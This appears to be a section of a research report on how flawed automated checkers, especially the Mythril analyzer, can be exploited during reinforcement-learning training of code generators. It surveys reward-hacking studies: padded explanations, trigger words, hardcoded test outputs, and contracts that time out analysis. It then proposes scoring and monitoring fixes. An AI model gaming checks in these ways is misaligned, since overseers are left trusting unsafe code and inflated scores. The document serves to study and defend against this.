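The papers use "false positive" in the opposite sense from security tools. When Mythril gives a vulnerable contract a clean report, the analyzer has produced a false negative, but the reward has produced a false positive because it accepted a bad output. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* calls such cases silent false positives. The text below uses "wrong acceptance" and "wrong rejection" because they are less confusing.

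### Random errors and errors a model can steer toward

A checker's errors are random if chance alone decides which outputs it misjudges. A model can't exploit random errors, because no way of writing an output makes them more likely. Systematic errors depend on the task or the output, and a model can learn to trigger them if they depend on something it controls. Mythril makes both kinds of error. An analysis may time out because the machine happens to be busy, but a contract with enough independent conditions will time out on any machine.

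Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds by training small models to add and subtract decimals. The models started with about 20% of answers correct. The researchers then inserted one flaw at a time into a perfect checker:

| Flaw | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
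| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The two words had such different effects because a model that opened with "Certainly" still mostly did the arithmetic correctly, while a model that used "python" wrote a short program and made up its output.

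Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have under the true reward. Three of the eight savings contracts in the earlier group were safe, so a true reward would give each vulnerable contract an advantage of (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. Both contracts that timed out were vulnerable, so timing out has a conditional advantage of −0.77, although the clean-report reward gives those contracts +0.77.

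In the arithmetic experiments, triggers with a negative conditional advantage ruined the model if they were common at the start and faded if they were rare. If contracts behave the same way, a generator that times out Mythril on a quarter of its contracts is at risk, while one that does so on 1% may stop as it learns to write safe code. But the arithmetic models could always earn the reward legitimately, whereas a generator can't if the specification is too hard for it or if Mythril flags even the safe solutions.

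The experiment most relevant to Mythril's false alarms used a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Of the two models, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both avoided the wrong rejections and learned arithmetic. If Mythril keeps flagging a generator's safe withdrawal functions, the generator might likewise find a payment pattern that Mythril accepts, which would be harmless, or hide the functions from Mythril.

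A checker's error rate before training poorly predicted how much it would harm the models trained against it. A checker that accepted approximate answers only on one side of the correct value made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained against it ended up worse.

A model only had to write one word to use these triggers. Overloading Mythril while still passing the tests takes more skill, and timeouts may also be less dependable than a trigger word. Gupta and Joshi report that the models didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

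### Padding that an optimistic checker rewards

Most experiments can only estimate how good each output is. Arunkumar V avoided this problem by using authorization policies, sets of rules that allow or block a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data involved. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all and determine exactly which features settled a decision.

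The model, Qwen3-4B, has about 4 billion parameters. It receives a policy and a decision and explains the decision in a few sentences. The true reward combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Excessive length and stating the wrong decision each incur a small deduction. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true score was 2 · 0.375 / 1.375 = 0.55. Its score from the "sufficiency" checker was 1.00. That checker only tests whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so citing more features can never lower that score.

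Before training, the researchers measured each checker's selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two outputs that differ in true quality. A tie counts as half an error. A perfect checker scores 0, and a coin flip scores 0.5.

They then trained the model for 150 steps against each checker and tested it on 96 explanations for policies it hadn't trained on. It started with a true score of 0.731. Where the table has two scores, they come from two runs:

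| Checker | Flaw | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Stale policy | Lacks one rule | 0.07 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | Another model picks out the cited features | 0.09 | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as the same | 0.04 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature at this rate | 0.08 | 0.821 |
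| Noise, 15% | Same | 0.19 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Same | 0.35 | 0.641 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.45 | 0.714 |
| Recall-only | Ignores precision | 0.19 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The model trained against the sufficiency checker learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. By the end of the first run, the checker score on the test explanations was 0.940, but the true score had fallen to 0.667. This is reward hacking, because the measured reward rose while the quality it was meant to measure fell. The recall-only checker uses a different formula but led to the same padding. The explanations didn't get longer, so a length limit wouldn't have prevented it.

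The outcome-only checker failed differently, giving the model no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so whole groups scored 1.

Arunkumar V describes noise as merely diluting the learning signal, which seems too mild. At 15%, noise did about as much damage as the sufficiency checker, and the model ended up worse than it started. With ten features, an error rate of 15% per feature leaves only 0.85^10 ≈ 20% of explanations unaffected. But the noisy checker gave low scores, so a designer would probably notice the problem, whereas the sufficiency checker gave near-perfect scores.

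The stale policy, the coarse categories and the language model judge did little or no harm. Their scores were sometimes too high or too low, but they usually ranked the explanations correctly, and advantages depend mainly on how outputs in the same group compare.

The researchers call a checker optimistic if its errors give outputs too much credit on average, and pessimistic if they give too little. They fitted a simple formula to the 13 runs with flawed checkers:

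damage ≈ β · selection error · share of steps with a learning signal

Damage here means how far the true score ended below the average for the exact checker. The best-fit β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same selection error did about 2.3 times as much damage with an optimistic checker.

### What the second implementation confirmed

The researchers repeated the experiment with different training software, several settings and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, and the model padded its explanations every time. Optimistic checkers again did more damage for the same selection error. The ratio was 3.2, but its interval, from 1.0 to 10.5, is too wide to establish much beyond the direction of the difference.

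The amount of damage didn't replicate. Damage from the sufficiency checker averaged 0.218 in the original experiment but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the repeats. None of the explanations tested, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, accounted for the difference. The formula's values of β were also much smaller in the repeats, so it isn't a reliable way to predict the damage from a reward based on Mythril.

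In the repeats, the damage rose from 0.017, which could be chance, to 0.087 when the researchers gave Phi more preliminary training. This is worrying for code generation because the more capable model was better at exploiting the same flaw.

The experiment is good evidence that a small model can quickly find behavior that an optimistic checker overvalues. It is weaker evidence about timeouts, because padding an explanation takes almost no skill and the sufficiency checker always finished running.

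### Mythril's selection error

Selection error is easy to calculate for a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the analyzer misses a share m of vulnerable contracts and flags a share f of safe ones. Given one contract of each kind, it prefers the vulnerable one with probability m · f. It gives both the same score with probability m · (1 − f) + (1 − m) · f. Counting ties as half gives

selection error = (m + f) / 2

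The earlier test results then translate as follows:

| Contracts | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of eight savings contracts | 40% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 2026 comparison, first bug class | 69.5% | 4.5% | 0.37 |
| 2026 comparison, second bug class | 88.9% | 0% | 0.44 |
| Reentrancy test, 23 contracts of each kind | 9% | 91% | 0.50 |

These error rates are at or above the level at which the sufficiency checker caused harm. However, most of Mythril's selection error comes from ties, and in the second bug class it never scored a vulnerable contract above a safe one. Ties waste learning signal, but they don't by themselves push a generator toward vulnerable code.

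Whether Mythril's reward is optimistic or pessimistic on average depends on how many of the generator's contracts are vulnerable. In the earlier example with 100 contracts, 70 were safe and 74 got clean reports, so the reward was slightly optimistic. With the same error rates but only 5 vulnerable contracts, 95 would be safe and 79 would get clean reports, so the reward would be pessimistic. Even a reward that is pessimistic on average may give full marks to any contract that Mythril can't finish analyzing.

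### Noise that training tolerated

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they reversed the results for whole groups of eight programs. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% baseline reached with correct results. With 30% reversed, it was about two points below that baseline. These estimates are quite uncertain, and the 95% interval at the 20% level runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

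The mathematics explains why so much corruption does so little harm. Reversing every result in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

At p = 0.2, the model still gets 60% of the original signal, and it points in the right direction. Corrupting programs individually seemed to do more harm than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4% with individual corruption, 89.1% with whole groups reversed, and 90.0% without noise.

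The researchers drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so the errors averaged out. They say this noise doesn't represent persistent blind spots. Path explosion is such a blind spot because it affects the same contract every time. Their results are therefore reassuring about random variation in Mythril's running time, but not about contracts that reliably overload it.

They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter model as the judge, the trained model's true score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. This was a single run, and the researchers didn't establish what the trained model had exploited.

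Studies disagree about whether wrong acceptances or wrong rejections are worse. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Rate or Fate?*, when the two error rates added up to 70%, training ended at 14.6 with mostly wrong acceptances and 16.0 with mostly wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. Arunkumar V cites an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school math problems that found wrong rejections more damaging.

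Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates but note that their design can't settle the question. For each group of eight programs, they made one random decision about wrong acceptances and another about wrong rejections. If either error occurs alone, all eight programs get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group.

All of these comparisons use random errors, so they are weak evidence about errors that a model can trigger. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* does predict that learning stops when the two error rates add up to 100%. Mythril's rates add up to 100% in the reentrancy test.

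After comparing the studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

The errors in these experiments were mostly artificial. Zhang studied errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a widely used set of Python exercises with about three tests each. Zhang trained one copy of a small model on the original tests and another on about 100 additional tests per exercise. After 400 steps, the first copy had received 8.37 percentage points more reward. But on new exercises it scored only 0.20 points lower, and the true difference is unlikely to exceed 0.75 points.

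About half of the accepted programs that failed the additional tests were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty tests. The share of reward going to wrongly accepted programs didn't grow during training, even when Zhang doubled the number of steps for two other models. The models made most of the same mistakes before training.

This is the best evidence against a drift toward code that Mythril can't finish analyzing, since the errors were real and persistent and the models still didn't learn to exploit them. Two things limit this evidence. Both copies improved by less than three points on new MBPP exercises, so there was little progress for the weak tests to undermine. The errors were also concentrated in particular exercises, and a program that passes three weak tests is no help with the next exercise, whereas a coding style that overloads Mythril could work for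 many prompts.

In a logic experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, models were supposed to find a general rule that explained some labeled examples, but the checker, an ordinary program, tested only whether the labels came out right. The models learned to list the labels one by one, a shortcut that worked on every problem. From about step 250, the checker's score kept rising while the true score stalled.

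Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for weak tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in Python projects. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), the model wrote a patch that passed but behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one input. One patch returned the literal text that a test expected.

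Gupta and Joshi quote a rate of 28.5%, as does Arunkumar V, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the audit. In the current version, 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%) seemed vulnerable. Rajan compared the patches with the reference solutions and found that three of those tasks had accepted only the correct fix, which lowers the rate to 22.4%. Even that may overstate the problem, because the patches behaved differently from the reference solutions on an input described in the bug report for only 4 of the 49 tasks.

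With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate rose to 57.8%, so the number of gaps an audit finds depends on the model looking for them as well as on the tests. Mythril's miss rates come mostly from contracts not written to evade it, so they may understate the gaps a strong generator could find.

Models also write wrong fixes without being asked to. Rajan ran 873 of the recorded solutions used to train an open coding model. All 873 had passed their tests, but language model reviewers judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. One loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. Rajan didn't test whether these examples made the trained model worse.

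### Has an analyzer reward made code more complex?

No published experiment seems to have tested this. The training systems described earlier mostly use fast analyzers, which complicated code can't overload. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) likewise combines test results with warnings from pylint, a fast analyzer that inspects Python code without running it.

The two closest examples were mentioned earlier. In *Gaia2*, complex code overwhelmed a language model judge rather than an analyzer. SolAgent's contracts became more complex during revision, before any training.

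If a generator started to overload Mythril, reading its code might not reveal the problem. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well language models recognize reward hacking in TRACE, a collection of 517 synthetic coding sessions. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. Newer models may do better.

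TRACE covers 54 types of hack, including "timeout manipulation" and "complexity gaming". In its example of timeout manipulation, an assistant adjusts a time limit instead of making slow code faster. Complexity gaming means adjusting a solution's complexity to pass a threshold. Human reviewers rejected more of the proposed examples of complexity gaming than of most other types, because they found it harder to agree on what counted. Contracts that overload Mythril would be at least as hard to judge, since a contract with many independent conditions may be doing what the prompt asked.

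## How can the reward stop paying for unfinished analysis?

The most direct fix is to stop scoring unfinished runs as if they were complete. This requires more than a new reward formula, because Mythril doesn't report which runs it finished. Each fix also has a drawback and may give the generator a new way to exploit the reward.

No published experiment seems to have tried any of these repairs while training a generator against a symbolic executor. A few resemble methods used in other training projects, such as REAL's penalty for programs that don't run, SecCoderX's length score and the use of Slither as an outside check on SmartCoder-R1; the rest are proposals.

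### A separate score for unfinished runs

Under three-way scoring, a script sorts runs into clean, flagged and unfinished, and gives a 1 only to contracts that Mythril finished analyzing without finding an issue. In the earlier group of eight savings contracts, this lowers the mean reward to 3/8 and changes the advantages as follows:

| Contracts | Timeouts score 1 | Timeouts score 0 |
|---|---|---|
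| 3 safe | +0.77 | +1.29 |
| 3 vulnerable, flagged | −1.29 | −0.77 |
| 2 vulnerable, timed out | +0.77 | −0.77 |

The result is this good only because every contract that timed out was vulnerable. If a safe contract had timed out, it would have received −0.58, the same as a contract with a known bug. Over many prompts, this penalty pushes the generator toward designs that Mythril can finish analyzing.

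Pressure toward simpler code is welcome when a simpler design does the same job. Code with fewer independent decisions is also easier for human reviewers to check. If a contract will hold a lot of money, being unable to analyze it is a good reason not to publish it.

The pressure does harm when the difficult part is necessary. OpenZeppelin, a widely used library, has a `mulDiv` function that multiplies two numbers and divides by a third, even if the product is too large for 256 bits. Certora's *Timeouts* describes it as difficult for the company's verification tool, and Mythril would probably struggle with it too. A generator that lost its reward for using `mulDiv` might write `x * y / d` instead. This version aborts if `x * y` overflows, even when the result would fit, and tests with small amounts wouldn't reveal the difference.

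Before training, a designer could run Mythril on a known good solution to each prompt. If the analysis times out, the prompt needs a different checker or a longer limit.

Three-way scoring can also leave the generator with little to learn from. If the time limit is so short that 90% of contracts time out, and timeouts are independent, then 0.9^8 ≈ 43% of groups of eight contain no finished run, and the generator learns nothing from them.

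Partial credit for timeouts would not always stop training from reinforcing them. With a score of 0.5, the two timed-out contracts in the group of eight would have an advantage of exactly 0. But on a hard prompt where Mythril flags the other seven contracts, a lone timeout would still have an advantage of +2.65, the same as with full credit. Even a score of 0.01 would give the same result, because the group's standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the score.

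Another option is to leave unfinished contracts out of the group. The three safe contracts would then get +1 and the three flagged ones −1, and the timeouts would have no direct effect on training. This avoids penalizing safe contracts that are hard to analyze. But training would still make flagged contracts less likely without directly discouraging unfinished ones, so the generator could still drift toward unfinished contracts, though more slowly.

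### How a verification competition scores "unknown"

Software verification has a long-standing precedent for scoring unfinished runs. SV-COMP is an annual competition for tools that try to prove programs correct or find their bugs. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report that this year's edition ran 61 tools for C on a set of 36,402 tasks. The points have been essentially the same since 2021:

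| Tool's answer | Program is correct | Program has the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | −32 |
| Has the bug | −16 | +1 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

SV-COMP counts a timeout, a crash or running out of memory as "unknown". According to its *Call for Participation*, correct proofs earn more points than correct bug reports, and wrong proofs lose more than wrong bug reports, because proving correctness should be harder than finding an error. The penalties are large so that one right answer can't make up for a wrong one, and so that a tool that guesses at random ends up below zero. Penalizing wrong proofs most heavily also makes sense for users, because a false alarm takes someone an afternoon to check, while a wrong proof may stop anyone from looking for the bug.

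If a tool is right with probability p when it answers "correct", its expected score is 2p − 32(1 − p) points. This is positive only if p is above 32/34, or about 94%. Below that, "unknown" is the better answer.

Under these rules, Mythril would score −676 points on the earlier example of 100 contracts if its clean reports counted as proofs, while a tool that always answered "unknown" would score 0. Of the clean reports, 56 were right and 18 were wrong, which gives 2 · 56 − 32 · 18 = −464 points. The alarms add 12 − 16 · 14 = −212.

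A reward designer can't simply copy SV-COMP's −32 penalty for missing a bug. SV-COMP's organizers have an expected answer for each task, but a designer learns that Mythril missed a bug only if another check finds it. SV-COMP also scores the tool, which gives the tool's developers a reason to have it report when it gives up. The clean-report reward scores the contract instead, so Mythril's developers get no such incentive.

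Other SV-COMP rules transfer more easily. In many categories, a tool that reports that a program is correct must also supply a witness, a file of facts that helps a second program, called a validator, confirm the answer. If no validator confirms it, the tool gets no points. In 2026, the organizers cut the time for checking witnesses from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem is to solve.

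A similar rule for generated contracts would require the generator to explain why the contract is safe, for example by stating what remains true after every pass through a loop. More complicated code would need a more complicated explanation, so it would no longer be an easy way to earn the reward. The infrastructure for this is incomplete even at SV-COMP, which doesn't require correctness witnesses for programs in its array and heap categories.

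SV-COMP also limits each run to 15 minutes of processor time, with a separate 15-minute wall-clock limit to stop tools that hang. Doing the same with Mythril would make the reward depend less on how busy the machine is.

### Detecting unfinished runs in Mythril

The training script has to identify the unfinished runs. The easiest method is to time each run and treat any that reached the limit as unfinished. Counting solver timeouts requires a small change to Mythril's code, so that its detection modules catch `SolverTimeOutException` before `UnsatError`.

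Fixed bounds are harder to handle because, strictly speaking, Mythril leaves almost every useful contract unfinished. With a bound of two calls, for example, someone could always make a third. Scoring all these contracts as 0 would leave almost nothing to reward. The designer has to reward a narrower claim, such as "finished for two calls and three loop passes", even though a contract with a bug that appears only on the third call will still earn a 1. Running a random share of contracts with a higher bound would make exploiting this gap less reliable.

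Mythril also has a plugin that measures instruction coverage, the share of a contract's instructions that the engine has executed at least once. The plugin logs this share at the "info" level, along with the number of new instructions each transaction reached.

An analysis can cover every instruction and still miss most paths. Suppose the function with ten independent conditions has separate code for each condition's "yes" and "no" branches. One path that takes every "yes" branch and another that takes every "no" branch together execute every instruction, so coverage is 100%, but 1,022 of the 1,024 paths remain unexplored. High instruction coverage is therefore weaker evidence of a deep analysis than *Analysis View*, a guide to the now-closed MythX service, suggested.

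Low coverage is more informative. The plugin starts a record for a piece of code only when the engine executes it, so if deployment fails, the log should have no line for the contract's functions. A script should treat a run without that line as unfinished. If the second call still reaches many new instructions, a third call might reach more.

A model could meet a coverage threshold by padding the contract with code that is easy to reach. If Mythril reaches 600 of a contract's 1,000 instructions, coverage is 60%. Adding 1,000 harmless, easily reached instructions raises it to 80% without any further analysis of the difficult part. Coverage may also be overstated if the user turns on lazy constraint solving, because the engine then executes some code without first checking whether any input can reach it.

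### How other tools report incomplete results

Newer tools for smart contracts make unfinished runs easier to recognize. Halmos, a symbolic testing tool from the investment firm a16z, prints a separate warning for each cause, so a script could sort runs by warning name. According to its *warnings* page, `loop-bound` means a limit cut the exploration short, `counterexample-unknown` usually means the solver timed out, and `unsupported-opcode` means the contract used an instruction Halmos can't execute.

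The changelog of the symbolic executor hevm (2025) has a July 2025 entry saying that warnings now "lead printing FAIL", apparently meaning that a test fails if hevm couldn't fully explore some branches. The change is meant to keep users from mistaking such a contract for a correct one. Since October 2025, hevm has also had a dummy solver that returns "unknown" for every query, which would be useful for testing a reward script. If the script still gives any contract a 1 based on this solver's results, it has a bug.

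The Solidity compiler's built-in checker treats an unknown answer as a possible problem. If its solver runs out of time, the checker warns that the failure "might happen here", according to Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*. A reward based on these warnings would already give unfinished checks a 0.

The Certora Prover checks whether a contract satisfies rules that the user writes. Its report distinguishes a "hard stop", when the whole job reaches its two-hour limit, from a single solver query that took too long. Certora's *Understanding gaps between high and low level code* explains that the Prover follows loops for a fixed number of passes and can check that this number was enough. Users can instead choose to assume that it was enough, but the Prover would then miss bugs that appear only in later passes, as Mythril does.

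Even a finished proof is vacuous if no execution meets the rule's requirements, because then nothing can violate the rule. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives the example of a reasonable-looking rule that calls `deposit`, then `transfer`, and checks that the recipient's balance has gone up. Both calls use the same transaction settings, including the payment, but `deposit` rejects calls without a payment and `transfer` rejects calls with one, so no execution reaches the final check.

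By default, the Prover marks vacuous rules as verified, although Certora's *Vacuity* calls them meaningless. Users have to turn on the vacuity check, which can itself time out. Certora's *Prover Release Notes* (2025) list a fix from April 2024 that stopped the report from showing a rule as verified when its vacuity check timed out. Even a specialist company, then, had to fix much the same mistake that the clean-report reward makes.

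A generated contract could satisfy most safety rules vacuously by rejecting every call. hevm guards against this by failing a test if none of its branches succeeds.

### Second checks

A second checker helps most if it fails on different contracts than Mythril does. Fuzzers are a good candidate because they run the contract on ordinary inputs, so path explosion doesn't slow them down. If anyone can withdraw the savings contract's money because the programmer forgot to check the caller, a fuzzer has a fair chance of detecting the mistake, even if the contract has many unrelated branches.

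Fuzzers struggle to find rare inputs. In *Everything You Wanted to Know About Symbolic Execution for Ethereum Smart Contracts*, Tolmach tested a function with an assertion that fails only for the input 6912213124124532. The fuzzer in Foundry, a popular testing toolkit, didn't find that input even with more attempts, while Mythril found it in 2.7 seconds.

To get past both Mythril and a fuzzer, a generator would have to write a bug that needs a rare input and lies in code Mythril can't finish analyzing, which is less likely to happen by chance than either one alone. hevm's developers recommend Echidna, a fuzzer that tests properties written by the user. Another fuzzer, ItyFuzz, saves the contract's state and resumes from it, so it can test longer sequences of calls without repeating the early ones. Neither Mythril nor a fuzzer guarantees that a contract is safe. Because a fuzzer can always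 run longer, a designer needs to set a fixed number of attempts, along with a rule for handling crashes.

**Proofs of stated properties** can catch mistakes that Mythril has no module for. A rule that interest never exceeds 5% a year would expose the savings contract that pays 5% a month. However, someone has to write rules for every prompt, and if the generator does it, it can learn to write trivially true ones. Certora's *Coverage Info* describes a feature that shows which parts of the code and the rule mattered to a proof. This could help expose trivial rules, though the feature's fast mode can be very imprecise.

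Proofs also time out. When they do, Certora suggests either replacing a difficult function with one that can return anything, which may cause false alarms, or holding constant a value that appears in many multiplications, which may hide bugs. If a script applied the second remedy to every timeout, the reward would again go to code that had not been fully analyzed.

**A withheld analyzer** is one that the designer never uses in the reward or any other part of training. If Mythril's scores improve during training and the withheld analyzer's don't, the generator may be exploiting Mythril. This comparison won't reveal bugs that both tools miss, such as the predictable randomness that neither Mythril nor Slither detected.

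Language models can also act as auditors. They read the source code, so path explosion doesn't affect them directly, and they can consider what the contract is supposed to do. In Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, the researchers gave 15 models pairs of nearly identical contracts, only one of which had the vulnerability. The models raised many false alarms and relied partly on the names of variables and functions. Asking for different kinds of reasoning traded missed bugs against false alarms. (The paper's 92% accuracy figure is for the program that sorted the models' answers, not for the models' ability to find bugs.)

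Using such an auditor as the reward would encourage the generator to choose reassuring names and comments. SV-COMP's organizers reserve the right to rename variables and change comments so that tools can't recognize individual tasks. A designer could do the same before each audit, but this would also remove some accurate clues about the contract's purpose. Training against a language model judge is one of the few fixes that researchers have tried. It modestly improved safety in SecCoderX, but the true score fell in the experiment by Plesner and colleagues.

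### Rerunning a random sample

Long time limits are affordable if only a few contracts get them. Suppose a designer reruns a random 2% of contracts with 50 times the usual limit. The extra cost is 0.02 · 50 = 1 times the original cost, so the total doubles. For 8,000 contracts, if every run uses its full limit, one machine would need:

| Plan | Analysis time |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds each | 133 hours |
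| 60 seconds each, plus 50 minutes for a random 160 | 267 hours |
| 50 minutes each | 6,667 hours |

The audits take 96% less computing time than running every contract with the long limit, and they give a rough estimate of what the short runs miss. If about 118 of the 160 contracts had clean reports and the longer runs found bugs in 12 of those, then roughly 5% to 16% of all clean reports miss a bug that the longer runs can find.

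But more time won't expose everything. If each independent yes/no decision doubles the work, 50 times as much time covers only five or six more decisions. A contract with 20 more decisions than the original time limit can cover would still time out in the audit. Audits should therefore also change the method, for instance by adding a fuzzer, leaving storage unconstrained or asking a human expert to read the contract.

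Audits can measure a problem more easily than they can deter it. If a hidden bug earns 1 when nobody audits the contract and −P when an audit exposes it, the average reward at an audit rate of 2% is

0.98 · 1 − 0.02 · P

This falls to zero only at P = 49, assuming the audit always finds the bug. If the audit finds it only half the time, P has to be 99.

With GRPO, even a large penalty for failing an audit wouldn't work as intended, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. If seven contracts score 1 and the eighth scores −49, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0. A designer could skip the division, but then one unlucky audit would dominate an entire update. It seems more sensible to use the audits to find gaps in the reward and then fix them.

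### What to watch during training

The timeout rate is the most obvious number to record. If it rises from 1% to 2% of 8,000 contracts, timeouts go from 80 to 160, far more than chance would explain. The cause could still be an overloaded machine. The designer can check for this by rerunning Mythril on the same set of old contracts at regular intervals and seeing whether the analysis takes longer.

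Solver statistics help explain a rise in unfinished analyses. In Tolmach's test, Mythril reported sending 76 queries to the solver and spending 0.31 seconds on them, about 4 milliseconds each. If the number of queries grows, the contracts probably have more paths, but if each query takes longer, the cause is more likely arithmetic or storage.

Certora's tool rates a problem's path count, its multiplications and divisions of unknowns, and its memory use as low, medium or high. Similar ratings would let a designer notice difficult code before it times out. They are only a rough guide, since Certora has seen solvers fail on formulas with 10 of these multiplications and divisions and succeed on others with 120.

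Branch counts and gas use are easy to record but harder to interpret. Extra branches may just mean extra features, as they probably did in SolAgent. The designer should compare contracts written for the same prompt and check whether the new branches help pass any tests. Gas use may barely change, since code that multiplies paths can use little gas.

Warning signs such as branch count are more useful if they stay outside the reward and someone investigates when they change. If the reward penalized branches, the generator could encode the same decisions in arithmetic, which would keep the branch count low and make the constraints harder to solve. The most suspicious pattern is a rising average reward with more timeouts and no improvement on the withheld analyzer.
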